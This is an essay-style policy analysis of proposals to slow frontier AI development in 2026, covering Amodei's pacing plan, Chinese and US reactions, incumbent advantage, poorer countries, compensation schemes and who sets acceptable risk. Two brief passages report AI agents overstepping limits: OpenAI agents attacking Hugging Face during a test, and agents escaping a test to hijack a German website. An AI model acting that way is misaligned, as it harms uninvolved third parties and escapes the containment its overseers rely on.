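On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the July statement and called for a slowdown to begin. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He proposes three steps:

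1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to check that everyone complies.

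Amodei acknowledges that delay harms people, and mentions that his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he says that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If American companies and the United States give up neither, much of the burden has to fall on someone else.

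### How Beijing and Washington replied

Much of that burden would fall on Chinese companies. Amodei argues that the United States can slow down only as far as its lead allows, so he wants to protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports. He also wants a crackdown on "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry called the essay fearmongering two days after it came out. The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script".

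Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang looked beyond these official statements in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026). They found that state media had attacked Amodei's remarks about China far more than the idea of slowing down. Among Chinese technology and policy experts, they found scepticism about his motives and whether the plan could work, but no general rejection. Some influential people told them they were increasingly worried about the risks and interested in pacing as a response.

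This affects what kind of burden the chip controls impose. If Chinese companies would race ahead regardless of what they were offered, a Western slowdown achieves little unless somebody holds them back, and their losses are a necessary part of lowering the risk. If China would accept the same limits as the United States, the controls are more like the nurses' detour. The conversations that Sheehan and Zhuang report give some hope that it would, but a few experts can't commit the Chinese government.

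Officials in Washington objected that the United States would lose to China. Trump said that the country was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would hand China the advantage and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to hold the companies responsible for what they build, but also to stay ahead of China. Johnson's and Bessent's statements appear in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a *Global Times* article whose Chinese experts conclude that Amodei and his American opponents share the goal of containing China.

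At the end of September, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

These politicians were partly talking about an advantage that only one country can have. The White House's page on *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. Unlike dominance, a lower risk of catastrophe can benefit everyone. A government that values both will count losing its lead as a drawback of precaution, even if its citizens end up safer.

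### Does a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed Amodei's call to slow AI development on the day he published it, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Critics soon suggested that the companies were acting in their own interest. The writer Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

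*Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, which EconoTimes republished from The Conversation, lists several ways the leading AI companies could benefit from a slowdown. Expensive safety standards and chip controls could stop smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A pause could also help delay stricter laws, give the companies time to recoup their spending, and provide a respectable excuse if their models stop improving.

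A common rule that slows AI development could raise the leading companies' profits, which matter more to their owners than revenue. These companies would probably give up more revenue than anyone else, because they have the most to sell, but they could also spend less. Suppose a leading company would take in $20 billion next year and spend $15 billion of it on training a new model, because its rivals are doing the same. If a common rule slows them all down, the company might take in $15 billion and spend $6 billion. Its revenue falls by $5 billion, which may be more than a small rival's total revenue, but its profit rises from $5 billion to $9 billion.

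Its customers would bear some of that burden through worse models or higher prices. In most industries, competitors who agreed to improve their products more slowly would break competition law. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Whether a slowdown protects the leader also depends on whom it slows. Suppose a leading company is six months ahead of a follower, and both progress at the same speed when nothing holds them back. A rule then applies for a year. The head start in the last column is the time that the follower would need, at its own new speed, to reach the leader's level at the end of that year:

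| Rule | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Leader's head start after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full | Full | 6 months |
| Limit on the leader only | Half | Full | None |
| The same limit on both | Half | Half | 12 months |
| Limit on the leader, chip controls on the follower | Half | A quarter | 36 months |

A seemingly fair limit that halves everyone's speed doubles the leader's head start, because the follower needs twice as long to cover the same distance. Chip controls lengthen the head start much more. A limit on the leader alone removes it, which might help explain why companies behind Anthropic would welcome a slowdown. Followers can often catch up faster than this by copying the leader, which is why Amodei wants to stop distillation.

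The table also shows why it is hard to avoid protecting the leader. If the limit applies only to the leader, the follower catches up after a year and can then push ahead into the dangerous territory the rule was meant to keep everyone out of. A lasting slowdown has to hold back the followers at some point, so lowering the risk requires some protection for the leader. But a government could let followers catch up first, by setting the limit at a level of capability they have not yet reached, and they could then compete at that level.

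Safety standards can also hurt small companies by costing money. A team of outside evaluators that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that brings in $10 million. Most of this burden can be avoided if regulators exempt companies that train only small models, or if a public body pays for the evaluators.

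The charge of self-interest is plausible, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026) ("1,100 people in Silicon Valley call for a mechanism to control the speed of frontier AI"), the Chinese technology site Huxiu's report on the July statement, says that regulation raises the barriers to entry and helps large companies keep their position. It also says that the signatories had really seen AI's capabilities growing faster than people could check and repair the systems.

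### Countries without frontier companies

Most countries have no frontier AI company, so they would lose little profit if the industry slowed down, but they face much of the same danger. EconoTimes mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hijacked a public website. The website was German, and its owners had no share in OpenAI's gains from the experiment.

Governments of countries without frontier companies often talk more about access to AI than about precaution, though they might be expected to support precaution most strongly. In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI meant ensuring access for everyone as well as managing risks and rivalries. He said access mattered especially in the Global South, where computing power, skilled people, data and money are scarcest. He also called for open-source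 systems. Chip caps and limits on downloadable models would restrict access to both computing power and open models.

Poorer countries also have few other ways to take part. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* observes that many of their governments already have large debts and can't afford programmes to build an AI industry. Their best opportunity is to help local businesses use AI that already exists. Such a country depends on what others will sell or give away, so it can lose a great deal from a rule it had no part in writing.

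An example with made-up numbers shows how these interests can conflict. Suppose a year's slowdown lowers the risk of catastrophe by an amount that people everywhere value at 5% of a year's income. The other figures are also percentages of a year's income:

| Country | Loss from getting new AI later | Loss of AI companies' profits and wages | Gain from lower risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, with frontier companies | 3 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
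| Rich, without them | 3 | 0 | 5 | +2 |
| Poor, without them | 7 | 0 | 5 | −2 |
| Poor, without them, but existing models stay available | 2 | 0 | 5 | +3 |

The rich country with frontier companies opposes the slowdown because it would lose profits, while the rich country without them supports it because it gets the same safety at less than half the cost. In the third row, the poor country loses more from the delay because AI would have done work that nobody there does now, such as reading X-rays in districts without a radiologist. This fits Jones's prediction that poorer people would accept more risk for growth.

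The last row describes the same poor country under a different rule, which slows the development of new models but leaves existing ones available to everyone. A clinic that has just started using AI can benefit from existing models for several more years, so it loses little if the next generation is late. The poor country now gains from the slowdown, and gains more than the rich country without frontier companies.

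The real figures may be very different, and every country's interests are more complicated than a row in a table can show. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have large companies that make chips or the machines for producing them, and would lose sales. Pension funds all over the world own shares in American technology companies. A poor country whose clinics lack electricity and internet connections might lose far less than 7% from a general delay, but only because new models would take years to reach those clinics anyway and the country was getting so little from AI.

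Blomquist and colleagues described the fear that safety rules would slow poorer countries' access to AI, as limits on emissions might have slowed their industries. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Poor countries that want electricity and steel have to build power stations and factories, so a global limit on emissions restricts what they do at home. But very few of them train frontier models, so a limit on the riskiest training would mostly restrict companies in the United States and China. An Indian or Kenyan government could consistently support a strict limit on such training while opposing a cap on the chips it buys and a ban on the models its schools have already downloaded.

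## Whether the losers can be compensated

A country that loses from precaution could still end up better off if the countries that gain paid it enough. When a slowdown's benefits to the world exceed its harms, the winners can in principle compensate every loser and still gain. In the three-group example, the first two groups gained about 74 units from 6.3 months of testing and the third lost about 14, so a payment of 15 to the third would have left all three better off.

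A defender of premise 2 can best repair it by proposing to compensate the losers, because this admits that some people lose and offers them a remedy. Like Lindahl's scheme, though, compensation works only if somebody actually pays.

### Payments that nobody makes

Economists have a standard for judging a change by whether such payments are possible, called the compensation test or Kaldor-Hicks efficiency. Nicholas Kaldor proposed it in 1939, using the example of Britain's Corn Laws, which kept bread expensive until parliament repealed them in 1846. Repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt people who owned farmland. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* describes Kaldor's view that an economist could recommend repeal if the winners could have fully compensated the landowners and still gained, and that whether they should pay was "a political question".

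Hicks (1939), the other inventor of the compensation test, explained in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* why economists wanted such a test. A Pareto improvement is a gain from any point of view, liberal or socialist. But if a change helps some people and hurts others, an economist has to weigh one person's satisfaction against another's, and there is no agreed scale for doing so. The compensation test seemed to avoid this weighing.

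The economist Amartya Sen calls compensation tests "either redundant or unconvincing". If the winners do pay the losers, nobody has lost, and we can see that without the test. If they don't pay, the losers are still worse off, and it is unclear why it should matter to them that the winners could have paid.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis sometimes answer that governments make thousands of decisions, so a person who loses from one will gain from others, and nearly everyone ends up better off. This argument is reasonable for roads and bridges but much weaker for a decision about advanced AI, because a government may make such a decision only once or twice, and some of the losers won't outlive it.

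The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out that the test also favours the rich, because they can offer more money for whatever they want. Suppose the added safety from a delay is worth $5,000 to a banker, while a farmer would lose $300, a quarter of her yearly income, even after counting her own added safety. The delay easily passes the test, even if the banker pays her nothing and she goes hungry.

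In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found a logical problem with the test, which is that it can approve a switch from one policy to another and also approve switching back. Suppose the first policy gives Adam four loaves of bread and Eve two bowls of soup, and the second gives Adam two loaves and Eve four bowls. Adam would gladly give up two loaves for a bowl of soup, and Eve two bowls for a loaf. Under the second policy, Eve could give Adam a bowl and both would be better off than under the first, so the test approves switching to the second. But under the first policy, Adam could give Eve a loaf and both would be better off than under the second, so the test also approves switching back.

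This problem can arise when a policy changes relative prices. Feldman concludes that economists who use the test have to hope that prices won't change much. That may be reasonable for a new bridge, but advanced AI could make some kinds of work almost free, so speeding up or holding back its development might change prices a lot.

These objections don't apply when people are actually compensated. Past efforts to provide global public goods give some idea of how often that happens.

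### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox left almost no losers. World Health Organization members voted for it unanimously in 1959 but provided little money, and the intensive campaign began only in 1967. It cost about $23 million a year until 1979, according to the Center for Global Development. Foreign donors paid $98 million in total, and the countries that still had the disease paid $200 million.

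*The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* reports that, in return, the world avoided an estimated 1.5 million deaths a year and gained about $1,070 million a year. About $350 million of this went to industrialised countries, which could stop vaccinating. At those rates, the donors' contributions and the campaign as a whole each paid for themselves in less than four months.

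*Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, as saying that the countries that bore two-thirds of the cost spent, with few exceptions, little more than they were already spending to control the disease. Some individuals did lose. The vaccine killed one or two of every million people who received it for the first time, and in South Asia some vaccinators used force on villagers who refused.

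Even so, the campaign struggled to raise money, nearly ran out, and could have failed. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, calculates that its benefits were more than 400 times its costs and argues that, in theory, no country should have had a reason to free-ride. If governments were this slow to pay for something that benefited nearly everyone, we shouldn't assume they will pay generously to compensate other countries.

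Smallpox is also an unusually easy case, because nobody earned a living from the virus or hoped that it would cure their cancer.

### The ozone layer

People earned a living from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that cooled refrigerators but damaged the ozone layer, which protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs. Developing countries had used very little of them, but many of their citizens hoped to buy a first refrigerator. The treaty gave these countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year.

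The extra time wasn't enough to bring in China and India, so in 1990 the members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, to which only the richer countries contribute. It pays the "incremental costs" of complying, meaning whatever a factory spends beyond what it would have spent anyway. If a refrigerator maker has to buy new equipment for $1 million but will save $200,000 in running costs, the fund can offer $800,000. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

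Three features made the promise of payment believable. Rich countries contribute according to the United Nations' scale for dividing its own costs, so they don't have to negotiate a new set of shares. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on the committee that approves spending, and neither group can outvote the other. The treaty states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the money and technology they receive.

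The fund has paid out more than $4 billion, and its budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million. Rich countries stopped nearly all their CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

Compensation therefore worked well here, but not for everyone. Some asthma inhalers also used CFCs, and the United States banned them at the end of 2008. The replacements were still under patent, so the average amount an insured American patient paid for an inhaler rose from about $14 to $25. The fund helped factories in developing countries, but no comparable scheme repaid these patients.

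Compensation was also fairly cheap because chemical companies could make substitutes, so a family in Delhi could still get a refrigerator. For AI, the closest equivalent would be an older or safer model that does the same job as the one a government is holding back. Where such a model exists, a fund could pay for the switch, as the ozone fund did. But if a patient needs a drug that only the newer model can design, there would be no substitute for the fund to pay for.

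### Nuclear weapons

In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China kept theirs, though France and China joined the treaty only in 1992. In return, all members were to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming.

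This was compensation in kind, and the treaty did not set an amount or a deadline for it. Voluntary contributions of roughly €90 million a year fund the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical help with uses of nuclear technology such as radiotherapy. The United States alone spends hundreds of times as much on its nuclear weapons.

Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty say the nuclear powers broke the bargain. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and still has about 12,000, and the nuclear powers are modernising theirs. India never joined the treaty, and it tested weapons in 1974 and 1998, but in 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted it from their restrictions. A country that had accepted the treaty's limits for decades could fairly ask what it had received that India hadn't. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear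 weapons, and none of the nuclear powers has signed it.

The nuclear powers reply that they promised to negotiate, not to disarm by a certain date, and that a fall of more than 80% in the number of warheads is substantial. The first point is legally weaker than it sounds, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that they must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

The treaty has still done most of its members a lot of good. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might soon have nuclear weapons, and today nine do. A country can gain from its neighbours' restraint even if it never fully receives the promised compensation, which helps explain why only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

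But the order of events should worry countries considering a similar bargain over AI. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up their option at the start, while the nuclear powers could put off disarming. Poorer countries will be in the same position if they accept limits on AI now in return for a share of later benefits. China and India did better over ozone by staying out of the treaty until the other countries had agreed to the fund.

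### Climate change

Most economists treat climate change as a free-rider problem between countries. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that conflict inside countries explains climate policy better. They say that a government acts when those who gain from climate policy defeat those who lose from it, such as coal companies and their workers, and that other countries' behaviour matters much less.

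They test two predictions drawn from the free-rider theory. The first is that governments will cut emissions when others do and stop when others stop. The second is that governments will do little until a treaty restrains free-riders. Using statistics, archives and interviews with officials, they find little support for either. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries were doing or whether a treaty was in force. The United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, for example, but enough other countries ratified it to bring it into force in 2005.

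Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that the standard models don't make either prediction, so the evidence can't count against them. Suppose, for example, that avoiding a tonne of emissions is worth $50 to the world and $5 to one country. That country will make any cut that costs it less than $5 a tonne, with or without a treaty, and it has no reason to stop if a rival does less. It is still free-riding, because it doesn't make the cuts that cost between $5 and $50.

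This is a strong reply to the test, and Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) answered it in the same journal issue. The reply does not refute a more modest claim in their 2020 article, that both theories fit much of the same evidence. If so, nobody has shown that free-riding is the main obstacle either. Melnick's model adds a third possibility, that countries learn from each other whether green policies are worth the cost. A country that cuts emissions cheaply then encourages others to follow. Something similar might happen with AI if one country required safety tests and its companies kept growing.

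Climate policy creates losers within countries, and governments have tried to compensate them. When Germany decided in 2020 to end coal power by 2038, it promised up to €40 billion to coal regions and €4.35 billion to the two main companies that mine and burn lignite. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and used more than half of the revenue for tax cuts and benefits, which left many households better off. Voters then elected a government that had promised to repeal the carbon price, and it did so in 2014. Even generous compensation can fail if people don't notice it or don't expect it to last.

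Payments between countries have been slower. In 2009 rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but they reached the target two years late, and much of the money was loans. Voters in the paying countries may also set conditions. In experiments in ten countries with large emissions, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger found that a country asking for transfers won foreign support only if it had made ambitious promises that didn't depend on the money. A poor country may not be able to afford such promises without the transfers.

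Because the conflict over AI is also domestic, a payment to a government may not reach the people who lose. If Washington paid India to accept a limit on chips, the Indian government would have the money, but a start-up that couldn't get chips might still close. The ozone fund mostly avoided this problem by paying for particular factories to convert.

### Proposals to share AI's benefits

The best known of several proposals for spreading the gains from AI is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a company donates all profits above a threshold such as 1% of world output.

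That would be about $1.2 trillion a year. Saudi Aramco made about $161 billion in profit in 2022, a record at the time, so it would have owed nothing. A company that made $1.5 trillion would owe $300 billion, or about $37 for each person on Earth.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that companies and governments are more likely to accept and honour such promises if they make them before the profits arrive. It is easier to give away money you don't have yet. But an early promise also leaves more time to change it. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. Six years later, in October 2025, it removed the cap in a restructuring that left the nonprofit with about 26% of the company. The nonprofit may still do well out of this.

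*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues, distinguishes three things countries could share: the inputs to AI, such as computing power; access to finished systems; and the financial proceeds. Access costs the giver least, but the giver can withdraw it, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026. Computing power gives a country more independence, but also more ability to build something dangerous. Money is the safest to share, but it is the hardest to get governments to give.

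In February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to build up AI skills, data and computing power in developing countries. That is less than 50 cents per person in those countries, and about 0.4% of what the largest technology companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure that year.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a Framework Convention, a treaty to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make decisions about it legitimately. Countries would first agree on general principles and then negotiate separate protocols with specific duties. One of the nine possible protocols covers benefit-sharing. It might involve taxing AI profits, transferring income or subsidising essential goods, but the proposal doesn't specify who would pay or how much.

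The terms of these schemes compare as follows, with the ozone fund as a benchmark:

| Scheme | Who pays | How much | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Windfall clause** | AI companies that sign | Profits above a very high threshold | A contract, for companies that choose to sign |
| **UN fund for AI** | Volunteers | Target of $3 billion | Nothing |
| **Framework Convention** | Undecided | Undecided | Nothing yet; a protocol would bind only countries that joined it |
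| **Ozone fund** | Richer countries, by a fixed scale | The extra cost of complying | A treaty duty to contribute |

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want countries to negotiate the protocol on catastrophic risks early, because the danger may be close and everyone has an interest in avoiding it. They add that governments can work on several protocols at once. The urgency is a good reason for this order, but the order would repeat the problem with the nuclear treaty if the safety limits took effect while the benefit-sharing talks dragged on. Poorer countries could protect themselves by refusing to ratify the safety protocol until the benefit-sharing protocol was ready, but this would prolong the period without safety limits.

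A larger difficulty is that most of these schemes share the gains from AI, whereas compensation would have to go to people who lose from precaution. Suppose a slowdown makes a clinic in Malawi wait two years for a better diagnostic model. The clinic loses during those two years, but a windfall clause pays out only after a company has become extremely profitable, and the slowdown would delay that too.

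Paying for such losses as they happen could be very expensive. In the made-up example, a slowdown cost a poor country 2% of a year's income. Fully compensating countries with a combined income of $10 trillion for the same percentage loss would cost $200 billion, roughly what rich countries spend on all foreign aid in a year and about 600 times the yearly budget of the ozone fund. Keeping existing models available to everyone, which turned the loss into a gain in the example, would be far cheaper than compensation.

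### Losses that money can't repair

Some people who would otherwise have lived will die during a delay, and nobody can pay them afterwards. A government could pay their families, which is worth doing but compensates different people.

It could also pay everyone in advance. Suppose a year's delay raises a healthy American's chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points, because new medicines arrive later. At the value of life that American agencies use, $10,000 would compensate her. But if the delay also lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, that benefit is worth ten times as much to her, so she needs no payment. Those who do need payment are mostly people who are already very old or very ill, and they have the least time to enjoy the money.

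It is also hard to say how much the losers should get. Feldman describes pricing a change either by what a person would pay to have it or by what they would accept to go without it. The two amounts are close for most purchases, but a dying woman with savings of $50,000 can pay at most that much to get a cure this year, and there may be no sum she would accept to miss it.

The compensation test can give opposite answers depending on which law it starts from. If the law allows companies to release AI unless someone pays for a delay, the people who want to wait must pay enough for a patient who wants an early release to accept the delay, and perhaps no one can. If the law requires a delay unless someone pays for an early release, she and other patients must outbid everybody who wants to wait, and they will lose. Economists can calculate both results, but they can't tell us which law to start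 from.

Even with this limit, a slowdown that compensated clinics, start-ups and poorer countries, and gave dying patients faster access to experimental treatments, would be much fairer than one that did neither. But it would still leave some people worse off, so it would not be a Pareto improvement.

### Who decides on the payments

Even when money can repair a loss, someone has to decide how much to pay and who pays it. Hicks noted that a gain can be divided in many ways without leaving anyone worse off. In the three-group example, any payment to the third group between about 14 and 74 units meets that condition. At 14 the first two groups keep nearly all the benefit, and at 74 the third group gets it. Everyone prefers each of these deals to no testing, so neither the compensation test nor expertise in AI is enough to determine which one to choose.

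The money to compensate the losers has to come from taxes or from companies that are reluctant to pay. In most democracies only the legislature can impose a tax, because voters should be able to remove the people who tax them. A panel of AI specialists could work out what a testing rule costs a hospital in Nairobi, but it would have no authority to tax a nurse in Copenhagen to cover that cost, and few voters would want it to have that power.

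So even with compensation, elected governments still have to settle a distributive dispute, now over the size of the payments rather than the length of a delay. This can be progress, because money is easier to divide than a testing period. Once governments have agreed on a formula, officials can apply it factory by factory, as the ozone fund's staff do.

The ozone fund had time to arrange compensation, though. Its members renegotiate the budget every three years, and chemical plants take years to convert. A safety agency might need to hold back an AI model within days, before anyone knows which clinics and companies will lose from it or for how long. Governments could set money aside beforehand, but they would have to guess how much. Without that money, the people who lost from a pause would have to wait for parliament to vote on their compensation. Parliament would probably then want a say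 in the pause as well, since it would have to fund the compensation.

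## Who sets the acceptable risk and who applies it

A parliament that pays for a pause will want some control over when pauses happen, but it may not want to judge every AI system itself. Under one proposal, elected politicians, or citizens chosen by lot, would decide how much risk is acceptable and who bears the burden of staying below that level. Experts would then measure each system's risk and hold back any system above the limit.

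In drink-driving law, legislators already set the limit and chemists measure whether a driver is over it. In 2014 the Scottish parliament lowered the limit from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, while England kept 80. A driver with 65 milligrams was then breaking the law in Edinburgh but not in London, although chemists in both cities would have measured the same alcohol level.

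The split means giving up premise 3 for the choice of a limit but keeping it for the measurements. It is also consistent with the views of Majone and Tucker, who both wanted elected politicians to make the big choices about values.

### Dahl's case against guardians

The best-known argument against letting experts set the acceptable risk comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl's book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book, Dahl (1985) attacks what he calls guardianship, Plato's idea that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. He chose nuclear weapons because they seem to be the strongest case for guardianship. Few subjects are as complicated, and none has worse possible consequences.

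Dahl argues that nuclear strategy depends on moral questions as well as technical ones. Deterrence prevents war only by risking it, so someone has to decide how large a risk is permissible. Someone also has to decide which targets are legitimate, and whether surrender could ever be better than fighting on. People who plan for nuclear war have no special training in these questions, and Dahl suspects that the work may dull their moral sense.

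Dahl thinks that even if a country could train experts who were good at both, they could not say which risks are acceptable. He imagines one strategy that will probably prevent nuclear war for ever, but would kill nearly all Americans if it failed, and another that is more likely to fail but would kill about a quarter of them. If the first has a 10% chance of failing and the second a 40% chance, expected deaths are about 10% of the population either way. Experts might establish all these numbers, but their expertise would still not settle which strategy is better.

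Dahl also cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that will kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the first, but when the researchers describe the same programmes differently, most choose the second. Sophisticated respondents change their minds as often as naive ones.

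This evidence shows only that experts have no special claim to choose. It doesn't show that voters would choose better, since ordinary people make the same mistake. Dahl's positive case for democracy is that people with unchecked power tend to abuse it, and that people's interests are safe only when they can defend them.

Dahl objects to giving guardians permanent power, which the public could take back only by revolution. A legislature can take back authority it has lent to an agency, so his argument leaves room for a safety agency that applies a limit other people chose.

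### A limit that five commissioners chose

Dahl quotes the mathematician John Kemeny, who led the presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Kemeny complained that even distinguished scientists had let their emotions distort their judgement. In response to his inquiry, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission promised to state openly how safe it wanted reactors to be. It published draft goals in 1982, invited comments, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted the final goals in August 1986.

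The commissioners wanted nuclear plants to add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby. They defined this as at most 0.1% of the risk people already faced:

| Kind of death | Yearly risk from other causes | Most a plant should add | Whose risk counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soon after an accident** | About 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million | An average person within a mile |
| **Cancer** | About 2 in 1,000 | 2 in a million | People within ten miles |

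Statisticians could supply the second column, but the 0.1% was the five commissioners' judgement about how much extra danger people should have to accept. The president had appointed the commissioners and the Senate had confirmed them, but voters couldn't remove them. Congress had asked only for "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The commissioners chose the number and engineers applied it, but both groups were unelected officials.

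The engineers also had to make choices. They can't count deaths from accidents that haven't happened, so they estimate how often pumps, valves and operators might fail together. In 1990 the commission approved a simpler target that they could check more easily, allowing serious damage to a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. With about 100 reactors in the country, that means one such accident every century, which might be less acceptable to someone who was happy with "0.1% of other risks".

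Legislators can't simply copy the 0.1% rule for AI. Capping the yearly extinction risk at 0.1% of the risk of accidental death would allow a chance of one in two million. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, or 20,000 times as much. A legislature could reasonably allow AI more risk than a power station, because some cures may be possible only with AI, while electricity can also come from coal and gas. It could also reasonably allow less, because a reactor accident wouldn't cause human extinction.

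### Who sets the limits for AI now

Frontier AI companies mostly set their own limits. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company lists dangerous capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, names the people inside the company who decide, and promises to withhold a model if the safeguards aren't ready, though it can also rewrite the framework.

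Mengesha points out that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer has passed the same threshold without them. Holding back might achieve little once a rival's equally dangerous model is on the market, but this exception gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's limit.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, involves a public authority. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. A developer that signs the safety chapter must define measurable levels of risk, explain which it considers acceptable, and not release a model that exceeds the acceptable levels. The chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

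The developer still proposes the limit on acceptable risk. The European Commission can question that limit, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the underlying law. These powers make it harder for a company to ignore its own limit or choose an absurd one, but two companies can choose different limits.

The newest international text, the Paris Call, doesn't set a common limit either. Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed it on 9 November 2026, alongside companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026). The text, published by the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), calls the risks "inherently global" and states that no country, company or international organisation can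 manage all of them alone.

The signatories of the Paris Call promise shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The United States and China did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak. A company that tolerates a 1% risk of catastrophe and one that tolerates 0.01% could both sign it and keep every promise. The signatories also want AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", but they don't explain which aims should take priority when these conflict.

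### Four proposals

Amodei's first plan for regulation, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), came three months before he called for a slowdown. It proposed treating frontier models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with "unacceptable risks". It could do so only for those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

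Amodei never explains who decides what is unacceptable, and the comparison with aircraft suggests that it would be the regulator. Aviation regulators want any single failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They reasoned that airliners were having about one serious accident per million hours, that faulty systems caused about a tenth of these, and that an aircraft might have 100 ways to fail catastrophically:

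1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Legislators could leave decisions about acceptable risk in aviation to specialists because nearly everyone wanted flying to be at least as safe as before, and records showed how safe it had been. For AI, there is no record of catastrophes to use as a baseline, and people disagree about the goal.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, would ask the public how much risk is acceptable. Their paper, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), compares the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 10 to each of two companies, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A company should then slow down if it thinks there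 is more than a 40% chance that its rival will too.

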